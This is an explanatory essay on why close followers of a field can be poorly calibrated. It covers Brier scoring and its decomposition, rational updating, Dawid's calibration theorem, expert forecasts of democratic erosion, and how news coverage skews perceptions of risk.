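# Why people who follow a field closely can still be poorly calibrated about it, and how to weigh attention against track record

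## How forecasts are scored, and why attention ought to help

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a person states and how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. Weather forecasters, psychologists and political scientists have all measured it. The probabilities stated by people who follow a field closely often match events poorly, and sometimes the errors lean in a direction that an outsider could have predicted. In other settings attention does help. Listeners tend to believe close followers, which seems reasonable because these people read the field's news every day, know its quarrels and can answer questions that would stump most others. A listener therefore needs to know how much weight to give a person's attention relative to their past accuracy.

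Bright Line Watch, an organisation that studies threats to democracy in the United States, for example, regularly asks American political science faculty how likely particular bad events are, such as election disputes that turn violent and kill more than ten people. In *The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, Little compared the answers from four rounds with what later happened. Across 69 events, with an average of 254 forecasts each, the experts gave an average probability of about 45%, but only 22% of the events occurred. In the October 2024 round, the average probability was 44%, and 11% of the events occurred. When an individual expert gave an event a probability above 90%, it happened 61% of the time.

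Taken together, these experts ranked the dangers very well. When Little took the median forecast for each event, only one of the 40 events with a median below 50% had occurred, compared with 13 of the 16 with a median above 75%. Familiarity with the subject also helped. Scholars of American politics were more accurate than colleagues in other subfields, and people who had answered ten or more rounds did better than people who had answered one or two. But even the scholars of American politics overstated the danger by almost 20 percentage points.

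Some of this could be chance, since the events are not independent, but Little thinks the gap is too large and too consistent across rounds for that. A more important limit of the survey is that all 69 events were bad, so the data cannot separate pessimism about democracy from a general readiness to expect whatever a questionnaire mentions. Members of Bright Line Watch take the possibility of pessimism seriously. In *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (2024), they wrote that they embody "exactly the heightened attentiveness to erosion" that critics suspect of biasing expert ratings. In its July 2026 survey report, *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026), the group still adjusts the experts' forecasts for their record of excess pessimism.

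### Calibration, bias and the Brier score

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that states how likely something is to prove true. Unless the number is exactly 0 or 1, a single outcome can't refute the forecast, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of the early research, describes the usual way to check calibration across many forecasts. The researcher groups forecasts with similar probabilities and plots each group's average probability against the share of its events that came true. A calibrated forecaster's points lie along the diagonal.

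Points can stray from the diagonal in different patterns, and the early rain forecasts that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed show two of them. In 1951, eight forecasters in Salt Lake City gave probabilities that were too high across most of the scale. This is directional bias, meaning errors that lean one way across many questions. The reviewers suspected a natural kind of hedging, since people more readily forgive a forecaster when they carry an umbrella for nothing than when they get wet. In a set of 4,138 rain forecasts from 1962, the low probabilities were too low and the high ones too high. This is overconfidence, meaning probabilities too near 0 or 1 for how often the forecaster is right. When the forecast is a range, overconfidence means the range is too narrow. In the experiments under review, people gave ranges that should have missed the true value 2% of the time but missed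 it 20 to 50% of the time.

The political scientists' errors resemble those in the Salt Lake City forecasts. Their lowest forecasts were about right. Events they gave less than a 10% chance, 5% on average, happened 3% of the time. At higher probabilities they overestimated more and more, and events they gave a 40 to 50% chance happened less than a quarter of the time.

To compare forecasters one also wants a single number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the one that most researchers now use. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and worried that scoring systems tempted forecasters to play the system instead of reporting what they expected. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Perfect foresight scores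 0, complete certainty in the wrong direction scores 1, and saying 50% every time scores 0.25. (Brier's original formula added the gap for "rain" to the gap for "no rain", which doubles all these figures. Little's "mean squared error" is the 0-to-1 version.)

The squaring is what makes honesty pay. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but announces *q*. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

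*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right. The second penalizes any forecast above or below the real belief, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. Brier wrote that someone who forecasts only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them is "fooling nobody but himself".

A single number does hide something, though. A forecaster can score badly through knowing little or through stating the wrong numbers about things known quite well. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to pull the two apart, and Lichtenstein and colleagues reproduce the result:

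**Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution**

Computing the terms starts with grouping forecasts that have the same probability. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast probability and how often its events happened. Uncertainty depends only on the questions. It equals the base rate (how often events of this kind happen) multiplied by one minus the base rate, so it peaks at 0.25 when half of the events happen. Resolution is the average squared gap between how often each group's events happened and the overall base rate. Larger groups count for more in both averages. The formula subtracts resolution because it represents knowledge, measuring how well the forecaster gives different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

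Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. A person who answers every question with the base rate has no calibration error, but no resolution either. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) makes the same point about weather forecasts, which are not difficult to make reliable (the meteorologists' word for calibrated) if they don't have to carry any information. Zhu and Ebert, writing on the verification of weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can in principle always restore calibration but can never improve resolution. If events that a forecaster gave a 90% chance have regularly happened 60% of the time, a listener with the records can read 90% as 60%, but can't separate events that the forecaster failed to tell apart.

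### How knowing something can cost points

A small example shows how far a forecaster's score can diverge from their knowledge. Suppose half of the events in some field happen. One forecaster follows the field closely, always says either 90% or 10%, and leans the right way 65% of the time, both for events that happen and for events that don't. Another knows nothing about the field and always says 50%.

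The attentive forecaster's squared gap is 0.1² = 0.01 when the lean is right and 0.9² = 0.81 when it is wrong, so the average is 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81 = 0.29. The ignorant forecaster gets a better score, 0.25, despite knowing nothing.

Murphy's terms show that the attentive forecaster's loss comes from poor calibration. Events that the forecaster puts at 90% happen 65% of the time, and events at 10% happen 35% of the time. Both groups miss by 0.25, which squared gives a calibration error of 0.0625. Both frequencies are 0.15 from the base rate of 50%, which squared gives a resolution of 0.0225. The forecaster's knowledge improves the score by 0.0225, but exaggerating that knowledge worsens it by almost three times as much.

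| Forecaster | Calibration error | Uncertainty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right 65% of the time | 0.0625 | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.29 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right 70% of the time | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Says 90% or 10%, right 75% of the time | 0.0225 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.21 |

The attentive forecaster, who says 90%, must be right 70% of the time to score as well as someone who knows nothing and always says 50%. When half of the events happen, this threshold is always halfway between 50% and the stated confidence, so a forecaster who is always certain must be right 75% of the time. An attentive forecaster who is right only 65% of the time is still worth listening to, because a listener who knew the record could correct for the overconfidence by reading each 90% as 65%.

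The political scientists were in a similar position. Their individual forecasts scored 0.20 on average, better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But only 22% of the events happened, so the uncertainty term was about 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.17, which is roughly the score for always saying 22%. Nobody could have known that figure in advance, so the comparison is a little unfair to the experts, but it shows that their calibration error was larger than their resolution. When Little corrected the individual forecasts for pessimism, their score fell to 0.14. The correction seems to draw on the same events it is scored on, which makes it look somewhat better than it is, but the size of the improvement suggests that the experts knew considerably more than their original scores reflected.

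### Attention, knowledge, expertise and skill

The phrase "someone who knows the field" can refer to close attention, knowledge, professional expertise or forecasting skill, and the evidence requires keeping these separate. Close attention means regularly following a field's news and debates, with or without professional training in it. Knowledge is what a person gets right about the field, and a quiz can measure it. Professional expertise is defined by training and role. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, counted people as experts if they had postgraduate education in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity, a definition they admit is crude. Forecasting skill can be seen only in a track record, which consists of a person's past forecasts and their scored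 outcomes.

In daily life people infer the last of these from the others. *Expert Status and Performance* reports workshops in which participants judged how well their colleagues would perform. In three of the workshops, these expectations rose with a colleague's years of experience, with correlations of about 0.5, and matched the colleagues' views of themselves even more closely. This agreement shows that a group shares an idea of who its experts are, but not that the idea is right.

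Experts sometimes forecast better than the public but still err in one direction. For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, including epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 laypeople to make four predictions in April 2020 about the pandemic's impact by the end of the year. Participants gave each prediction a range that was meant to have a 75% chance of containing the truth. The experts were more accurate and better calibrated, even compared with the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test, but they still substantially underestimated the pandemic.

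In a study of cancer research, closer expertise brought no such advantage. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* compared researchers' forecasts about replications of studies in their own area with their forecasts about other cancer studies. They were more optimistic about their own area, where 63% of their forecasts were at 75% or higher, compared with 51% elsewhere. Their Brier scores were also slightly worse there, though the difference could be due to chance. Collins describes a similar pattern in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*: in Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, expertise increased confidence more than accuracy.

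Knowing a subject also differs from feeling that one knows it. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that people who knew more about a topic were less likely to claim knowledge they did not have, while people who considered themselves experts were more likely to. Following a field every day presumably increases both knowledge and the feeling of knowing. Which grows faster is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ by field.

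### What has already happened and what comes next

Questions about current events can be about what is already true, such as whether a law has passed or how large an epidemic is now, or about what will happen. People who follow the news ought to have their clearest advantage on the first kind, because somebody has probably published the answer.

Even skilled forecasters miss events that have already settled a question. Since December 2025, Bright Line Watch has run a forecasting tournament on the website Metaculus, where many people give probabilities on the same checkable questions and are scored on them. One question asked whether a senior military leader would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post in 2025–2026. Nancy Lacore, a recently retired vice admiral, met those terms when she filed to run for Congress in January 2026. The forecasters' probability still stood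 at 7% until two AI forecasting systems drew attention to her case. Another question asked about government benefits to firms that had given money to groups linked to the president. The forecasters' probability stood at 13% when a qualifying contract had already been awarded.

Ignorance of the facts explained only part of the disagreement. The AI systems sometimes gave high probabilities because of past events that Bright Line Watch did not consider sufficient, so much of the disagreement was about what should count. The Metaculus forecasts and the median AI forecasts correlated at only 0.30 for 2025–2026, when some events might already have occurred, compared with 0.88 for 2027–2028, when none could have.

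The difference also affects calibration. *Components of probability judgment accuracy* compared people's answers to general-knowledge questions with their picks of basketball winners. On general knowledge, people chose the right answer more often and gave more accurate probabilities overall, but they were also more overconfident and worse calibrated. Perhaps people are more cautious about a game that has not been played because they realize they cannot know the result. If so, someone who follows a field closely may be least cautious about its present state. Mistakes about the present also carry into forecasts, which have to start from some picture of how things stand.

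### The argument from attention

The case for trusting close followers rests on three premises:

1. Close attention brings a person a fair sample of the relevant information about a field.
2. More such information makes the person's judgements more accurate.
3. People whose judgements are more accurate know better how far to trust them.

From these premises it should follow that people who follow a field closely are better calibrated about it than people who do not. Each premise sounds like common sense, so people rarely defend the conclusion. But nobody can be better calibrated than a person who always gives the base rate, so the comparison has to be with real people who do not follow the field, and they seldom do that. In the COVID-19 survey, the less informed people were also worse calibrated.

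In the first premise, "fair" means that what a close follower sees represents the field in the respects that matter for the question, even if the follower does not see everything. The premise fails if some kinds of event reach followers much more often than others and followers do not allow for it. Reading more would not help then, because a larger sample reduces random error but not the slant, so the follower becomes surer of the same wrong figure. The scores would show this as directional bias, with attentive people who use the same sources all missing on the same side. The bias would also appear in their answers about things that anyone can count, before any forecasting begins.

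The second premise depends on whether resolution improves as people learn more. It might not, because new information may repeat what a person already knows, or the outcome may depend on things that nobody can observe yet. Tetlock and colleagues expect experts to add predictive value, but they write that the amount depends on whether experts get the feedback on their accuracy that would teach them to turn knowledge into good forecasts. They also describe a professional temptation to expect the events one studies. Specialists in nuclear proliferation have reasons to see a high risk of proliferation, and specialists in identity politics have reasons to expect border conflicts. If every correct warning comes with many false ones, expertise adds nothing to prediction, however much the specialist knows.

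The third premise links accuracy to calibration. It has to be stated explicitly because a forecaster can satisfy the first two premises and fail the third, as the 65% forecaster does. The premise fails whenever people become more accurate but their calibration error does not shrink, usually because their confidence has risen at least as much as their accuracy.

Lichtenstein and colleagues reasoned that experts might be better calibrated because they have thought about the whole of a subject and so recognise the limits of what they know. To test this, they gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about general knowledge. The students got 76% right on both sets, so any difference in calibration would have had to come from this extra insight, but the researchers found no difference.

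Nearly half a century later, Yuhan Han and David Dunning put a similar question to experts in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts* reports that the experts were less overconfident than nonexperts in general. This may support the premise less than it seems to. According to *The Overconfidence Game*, the John Templeton Foundation's short account of the study, the experts were less overconfident because they got more answers right. When they were wrong, they were at least as confident as nonexperts, and sometimes more so.

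People can therefore look better calibrated without having learned anything about their own limits. In 16 sets of results that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, the share of correct answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. People adjusted their confidence to the difficulty of the task, but by too little. When confidence changes this little, an overconfident person who learns more will close the gap simply because their accuracy catches up with their confidence. On easy enough questions, the same person will end up underconfident, as the most knowledgeable participants in those experiments did. A fair test of the third premise has to hold difficulty constant, as the test with the psychology students did, or look separately at the answers people get wrong. Both of these tests were quizzes. Unlike the participants, a person who follows a field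 for years and gives probabilities about it can see how earlier forecasts turned out.

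## When an observer's errors can be predicted in advance

A person who can see how their earlier forecasts turned out should notice errors that keep leaning one way, and correct for them. If the pattern continues, and an outsider could have named its direction beforehand, the person may be reasoning badly or may have been unlucky. Even a careful, well-informed forecaster can be wrong about a whole field at once through bad luck, and from outside this can look much like bad reasoning. Probability theory limits what reasonable people can expect of their own future beliefs, and those limits help to tell bias from bad luck.

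### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance. There is a 40% chance that a report will come out tomorrow that would raise this to 60%. If no report comes, the probability has to fall, and the forecaster can already work out how far. The event can happen with the report or without it, and the two possibilities together must make up today's 30%:

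0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × *x* = 0.3

The report accounts for 0.24 of the total, which leaves 0.06, so *x* is 0.1 and the forecast must fall to 10% if no report comes. Someone who says "the report would take me to 60%, and otherwise I'd stay at 30%" is inconsistent, because those numbers imply a probability of 42% today.

The same reasoning works for any number of possible pieces of news. Today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. So anyone who expects the news to raise their probability on average should raise it now.

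The rule does allow people to know which way their estimates will probably move. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. That person will almost certainly become more confident, but only by one percentage point, which balances the 1% chance of falling to zero. The forecaster at 30% will probably move down by 20 points tomorrow, but has a smaller chance of moving up by 30.

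The rule also limits how far people can expect their estimates to move. Someone who gives an event a 1% chance can't think it more than 10% likely that their estimate will ever reach 10%, because those cases alone would lift the average of their possible future estimates above 1%. In general, the chance that a probability will grow *x*-fold is at most 1/*x*.

Carlsmith applied this reasoning to his own fear of a catastrophe caused by AI. In an earlier report, he had estimated a 5% chance of one by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then, which implies a risk of about 8% if such AI is built. But when he imagined facing machines that were better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that, and he concluded that 5% had been too low.

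He attributes this to how abstract a distant event feels, even to people who expect it. He imagines someone who is 80% sure that a future AI model will be alarmingly capable, and who would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model and at 10% otherwise. That person should say 42% today. Someone who goes by how the danger feels today might say 10%, then jump to 50% when the model they had expected arrives. People who follow a field closely could easily make this mistake, since following the news encourages them "to move only as far as the present has moved".

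All this assumes that the later belief will be better. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person afraid of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once they are on the plane. That person should not raise their estimate beforehand. A predictable change of mind therefore shows that the present belief or the later one is mistaken. Carlsmith usually trusts his later self, who will have more data, but he calls this a judgement call. Someone who follows a field and knows that every dramatic story will alarm them for a week may do better to distrust the alarm.

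Forecasts that drift steadily in one direction can also be reasonable. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes a politician who will win an election if, and only if, they avoid a gaffe until polling day. With three weeks left and a 50% chance of a gaffe each week, the chance of winning is one in eight. Each week without a gaffe doubles it, to a quarter, a half and finally one. After three such weeks, the forecaster will have revised upwards three times in a row, although each forecast was correct when made. Forecasts for questions with deadlines often drift downwards in the same way, as the chance that something will happen by December shrinks with every week that it doesn't.

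Carlsmith still regards ever-growing worry as a warning sign in most cases. Evidence should usually move people towards the truth, so someone who thinks a danger is unlikely should usually expect to become less worried as evidence comes in. He makes an exception for a small danger that depends on a likely development. If a technology has an 80% chance of arriving and a 10% chance of causing disaster once it does, the risk today is 8%, and it will probably rise to 10%. The technology's arrival alone would not explain a rise from 8% to 50%.

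### How much a probability should move

Augenblick and Rabin turned the rule about averages into a test that doesn't require knowing what the news was or how the forecaster should have read it. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in the forecaster's probability. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), the formula in Murphy's uncertainty term, with the forecaster's own probability in place of the base rate. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

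The proof is short. Let *p* be today's probability and *q* tomorrow's, so that the average of *q* is *p*. Then

average of (*q* − *p*)² = average of *q*² − *p*²

*p*(1 − *p*) − average of *q*(1 − *q*) = average of *q*² − *p*²

The right-hand sides are the same, so the left-hand sides are equal too. In the example of the report, both equal 0.06. The equality holds at every step, so it also holds for a whole series of forecasts. No uncertainty remains once the outcome is known, so a question that starts at *p* should produce total movement of *p*(1 − *p*) on average.

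Suppose a forecaster's probabilities for one event run 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.7, 0.3 and finally 0, when the event fails to happen. The squared changes are 0.09, 0.16, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.75. The expected total is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21, so the actual total is more than three and a half times the expected one.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 0.21 is an average over all the courses the news could have taken. Many would have been quiet. A path that goes 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0 has total movement of only 0.03, and enough quiet paths can offset some wild ones. Since movement is never negative, a flawless forecaster might produce a total of 0.75 or more up to 28% of the time, the limit at which those paths alone would bring the average to 0.21 (0.28 × 0.75). The true figure is probably much lower, but nobody can tell how much lower without knowing what news was possible. Augenblick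 and Rabin prove that for a question starting at 50%, total movement has less than a 5% chance of exceeding about 2.07, more than eight times the average. Too little movement on one question doesn't prove that a forecaster erred, since a politician's chances may rise from 50% to certainty in tiny steps.

Luck evens out over many questions, so the average becomes informative. Augenblick and Rabin examined almost 600,000 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The organisers recruited the volunteers through professional societies, research centres and alumni associations, and encouraged them to keep their forecasts up to date. The forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. People whose forecasts moved too much in one half of a year tended to show the same pattern in the other half, with a correlation of 0.71 among those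 who gave an above-average number of forecasts. Errors from careless reporting would have to be implausibly large to explain the excess movement.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Most of what daily readers see is presumably weak evidence, so they may change their minds too much from day to day and still too little when something decisive happens.

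Excess movement is a different fault from directional bias, and someone who follows the news can have either without the other. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who read every signal correctly but started at 60% when 50% was right. With 100 series of forecasts, the movement test flagged them 6% of the time, barely above the 5% false alarm rate it allows. Checking whether the average change was zero caught them 52% of the time. Augenblick and Rabin also point out that someone who forgets everything except the latest signal is well calibrated, even though their forecasts will swing back and forth forever.

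### One surprise can look like twenty errors

Only forecasts on many questions can reveal directional bias, but the number of questions can mislead when the outcomes all depend on the same thing. Suppose someone who follows an industry forecasts whether it will reach each of twenty milestones by the end of next year. If the industry is moving fast, it will reach all twenty, and if it is moving slowly, it will reach none. Nobody can observe its pace yet. The follower rightly gives the fast case a 20% chance, and so answers 20% to every question.

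If the fast case occurs, all twenty events that the follower put at 20% happen, giving a Brier score of 0.64, far worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. To an outsider, the follower would clearly seem to have expected change too slowly. If the questions were independent, the chance of this result would be about one in a hundred trillion. It was actually one in five, because all twenty forecasts depended on a single judgement about how likely the fast case was.

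Real questions are rarely so closely linked, but a looser link has much the same effect. If each milestone has a 90% chance in the fast case and a 10% chance in the slow case, the correct forecast is 26% for each, and in the fast case about eighteen of the twenty will happen. The British experts who underestimated COVID-19 in April 2020 were in a similar position, because all four of their predictions concerned the same pandemic and one misjudgement of its course could make them all wrong. The fact that many experts made the same mistake adds little evidence, since they were all forecasting the same events from much the same information.

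Repeated surprises are stronger evidence of bias than a single one. If a well-calibrated follower gives a fast outcome a 20% chance on three independent occasions, the chance that all three turn out fast is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. For a biased follower, who says 20% about things that happen 60% of the time, the chance is 21.6%, which is 27 times as high. A listener who initially saw a 10% chance that the follower had this bias should raise it to 25% after one surprise and to 75% after three.

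Even if a fast-moving industry tends to stay fast, the chance of three surprises in a row is still 0.8% by the follower's own reckoning, provided the follower saw each result before making the next forecast. A reasonable person who has watched one fast year takes it into account, so a new forecast of 20% means 20% given everything learned so far. The link between years would be a good defence if the follower had made all three forecasts at the same time. A hidden common cause can therefore explain twenty errors made at once, but not the same error repeated after each result came in, which is why repeated underestimates of AI progress are stronger evidence of poor calibration than one large miss.

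The political scientists in Bright Line Watch's surveys made consistent overestimates across rounds. To the extent that they knew the results of one round before they answered the next, this consistency is better evidence of bias than the number of events in any one round.

### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

The point about seeing each result comes from a more general theorem that the statistician Philip Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). Suppose a forecaster is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability. Each day they give a probability of rain for the next day, knowing all the results so far. Someone then selects days using any rule that relies only on what was known before each day's weather, such as choosing days with a forecast near 30% or days that follow a wet day. Dawid proved that, if the set of selected days keeps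 growing, the forecaster must be certain that the share of rainy days will approach the average forecast. This is because the forecaster expects the gap between forecast and outcome to average zero each day, whatever has happened before, so the gaps should cancel out in the long run.

A coherent forecaster therefore cannot admit any chance of being miscalibrated in the long run, "however strong the evidence against him might be". Dawid saw this as a problem for the theory of coherence, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and a sensible person ought to allow for that. Even recalibration, which means replacing a stated probability with the frequency at which such statements have come true, is incoherent here. The forecaster already knew the record when giving an event a 30% chance, so they can't also give it a 20% chance on the same information.

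Dawid advised forecasters to recalibrate anyway. He thought they should treat their own probabilities as tentatively as doctors would treat a diagnostic computer program, which they would repair or abandon once its predictions clashed with the results. He admitted that this incoherent procedure isn't guaranteed to do better than a coherent one.

In a comment published with Dawid's article, the statistician Joseph Kadane found the theorem less troubling, because coherence puts so few limits on what a person can believe. Someone can be coherent while being sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day. Kadane also doubted that anyone could state in advance how they would respond to every possible future discovery, as the theorem assumes.

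The situation is different when people answer a batch of questions without learning the results in between. In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) concluded that a coherent person then expects to be calibrated on a set of interchangeable questions only if they regard the questions as independent. The follower with twenty milestones doesn't regard them as independent, because they know beforehand that either all or none of the events will happen. The frequency therefore can't match the 20% forecast, and a reasonable person would have expected poor calibration on the batch.

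*Independence and Calibration in Decision Analysis* argues that people who are unsure of their own calibration can never treat two events as independent, even if the events are otherwise unrelated. If their forecast of interest rates is badly wrong, that is some evidence that they state probabilities badly, so it should affect the probability they give for an election result.

Gordon Belot's *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) argues that standard Bayesian theory makes a kind of arrogance compulsory. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of snow each day, and it snows whenever that probability is below 50% and never when it is 50% or higher. Some such sequence of weather exists for every coherent forecaster. Belot shows that sequences on which the forecaster ends up miscalibrated are typical, in a mathematical sense that does not depend on anyone's probabilities. Yet the forecaster must give the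 whole set of those sequences a probability of zero. Oakes (1985) had made a related point in reply to Dawid, constructing for a given forecaster a pattern of chances under which the frequency of rain would not match the forecasts.

How much this matters for actual forecasters is open to doubt, because weather does not react to forecasts and a sequence can be typical in Belot's sense without being at all likely. *Bayesian Humility* (2016) replies that the argument has no force against those who drop countable additivity, the assumption that the probability of one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive possibilities occurring is the sum of their separate probabilities. Dawid had thought that dropping it would not change the general conclusion. In *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, Nielsen and Stewart (2019) answer different critics, who in their view misread Belot, and say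 that a more compelling version of the argument is available.

None of these replies gives a listener a reason to trust a forecaster's confidence in their own calibration. Good and bad forecasters alike have that confidence if they are coherent and see the results, so a listener has to tell them apart by their track records. An outsider who has studied a follower's record can reasonably predict that the follower's next forecasts will be too low, even though the follower, who takes each forecast at face value, can't expect this.

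### Choosing the field after the fact

Dawid's theorem holds only if the person who picks the days does so before knowing the weather. Otherwise a critic could pick only the days that stayed dry and make even a well-calibrated forecaster seem to overpredict rain. People who complain that close followers of a field are predictably wrong often break this condition without noticing. They think of fields where the followers were famously surprised and overlook those where events went roughly as the followers expected.

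The effect can be large. Suppose the followers of a hundred unrelated fields are all perfectly calibrated, and in each field they rightly give a fast outcome a 20% chance on three independent occasions. The chance of three fast outcomes is only 0.8% in any one field, but the chance of this happening in at least one of the hundred is about 55%. If slow outcomes also have a 20% chance each time, and a critic counts three of those as well, the figure rises to about 80%. A critic who looks for a field with biased followers will therefore probably find one even if none exists, and by then the direction of the supposed bias will seem obvious.

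The claim that an outsider could have predicted the direction of an observer's errors is much stronger when an outsider actually did. Dawid likewise held that a long run of poor calibration must cast doubt on a forecaster if the critic chose the test in advance. Bright Line Watch comes close to meeting this standard. It lists events before anyone knows which will happen. It has also adjusted the experts' latest forecasts downwards, which amounts to predicting that they are too high, and that prediction could turn out to be wrong.

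## What following the news does to the picture of a field

An outsider who wants to predict which way a close follower will err needs some idea of where the errors come from, and an obvious place to look is what the follower reads. Editors choose what to print and readers choose what to follow, and neither group aims for a fair sample of the relevant information. This undermines the first premise of the argument from attention, which was that following a field gives a person such a sample.

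### Rare deaths and common ones

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared what Americans believed about 41 causes of death with the official statistics. In one experiment, the researchers told people that motor accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and asked them to estimate deaths from the other causes. People thought accidents killed about as many as disease, although disease killed 15 times as many. They also thought floods were deadlier than asthma, which killed nine times as many people, and that homicide was about as deadly as stroke, which killed eleven times as many.

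The researchers then went through 184 days of the local newspaper in Eugene, Oregon. It reported 278 deaths from homicide and 29 from suicide, although suicide was the more common cause of death. Tornadoes killed about 90 Americans a year and accounted for 36 of the deaths in the newspaper. It reported no deaths from diabetes or breast cancer, which killed tens of thousands.

Some of the participants belonged to the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation whose members presumably follow public affairs more closely than most people. League members picked the deadlier of two causes of death 76.8% of the time, compared with 71.3% for students. But both groups found the same pairs hard and misjudged them in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.93 between their answers.

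Knowing about the slant may not help a reader much in correcting for it. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed students an earlier group's wrong answers and asked for better ones. Students who were also told how publicity and vivid memories distort such judgements improved on the earlier answers 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for students who weren't told.

Newspapers still select stories this way. Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with their coverage in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer made up 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism made up more than half of the coverage. The three outlets differ in their politics but were very similar in which causes they wrote about, so a reader who follows all three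 for balance gets more coverage with the same skew in causes of death.

This account is weakest in assuming that news coverage shapes readers' estimates. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, reanalysed the 1978 data together with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland. In all three, the media gave dramatic causes of death more than their share of coverage, but only the original American participants overestimated those causes relative to less dramatic ones. Across the three studies, the evidence favoured the absence of such a bias in people's judgements by about seven to one. People's estimates followed the deaths they could recall among people they knew much more closely than they followed media coverage. Pachur looked only at how people ranked the causes, which could hide some distortions, but the result seriously weakens the common belief that readers' estimates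 simply copy the news.

News coverage may affect people's fear more than their estimates. In a 2024 survey that Our World in Data cites, 33% of Americans who often followed local crime news were extremely concerned about crime affecting them or their family, compared with 10% of those who rarely did. But people in dangerous neighbourhoods have good reason to follow crime news, so the coverage may not have caused this difference.

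Pachur's results suggest that people can discount a slanted source when they have a better one. Nearly everyone has known somebody who died of heart disease or cancer. But few people have friends in a foreign ministry or a chip factory, so the news may be all they have to go on when they follow diplomacy or chipmaking.

### Tests that people fail

Most people know about conditions in distant countries only at second hand. In 2017 Gapminder, a Swedish foundation that teaches global statistics, put 12 questions about them to about 12,000 people in 14 rich countries. One question was how many of the world's one-year-olds had received a vaccination: 20%, 50% or 80%. The answer is 80%. Each question had three possible answers, so random guessing would score 4 out of 12 on average. The average score was 2.2, and 15% of people got every question wrong, as fewer than 1% of random guessers would.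 Ignorance alone can't explain scores this low, so people must have held false beliefs, most of which made the world look worse than it is.

Education did not help. Hans Rosling, the professor of international health who co-founded Gapminder, wrote that some of the worst results came from Nobel laureates and medical researchers. *Why ‘Factfulness’ Cannot Save Us* (Current Affairs, 2021), which recounts this, attacks Rosling's politics and choice of facts but accepts the finding as one of his most useful. Rosling had first noticed the problem in a test on five pairs of countries. According to Gapminder, his own global health students did worse than chance, and professors at his university did about as well as chance. People who worked in the media did no better. Fewer than a third of them, in both Europe and the United States, correctly answered a question about measles vaccination, according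 to *The state of the world and why monkeys are smarter than you*, an online essay about the test.

One reader who commented on that essay suspected that Gapminder had picked the questions because people tend to get them wrong. The suspicion has some basis, since Gapminder describes its work as identifying widespread misconceptions through extensive testing. The 2017 survey also had a thirteenth question, on what climate experts expect to happen to global temperatures, which Gapminder left out of the score because 87% of people got it right. Including it would have raised the average only to about 3.1 out of 13, still below the 4.3 expected from guessing, so the choice of the other twelve is the bigger worry. Anyone who knows a field well could probably write twelve questions that its followers would fail. Such a test can show that certain false beliefs are common, but not how much of a person's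 picture is false.

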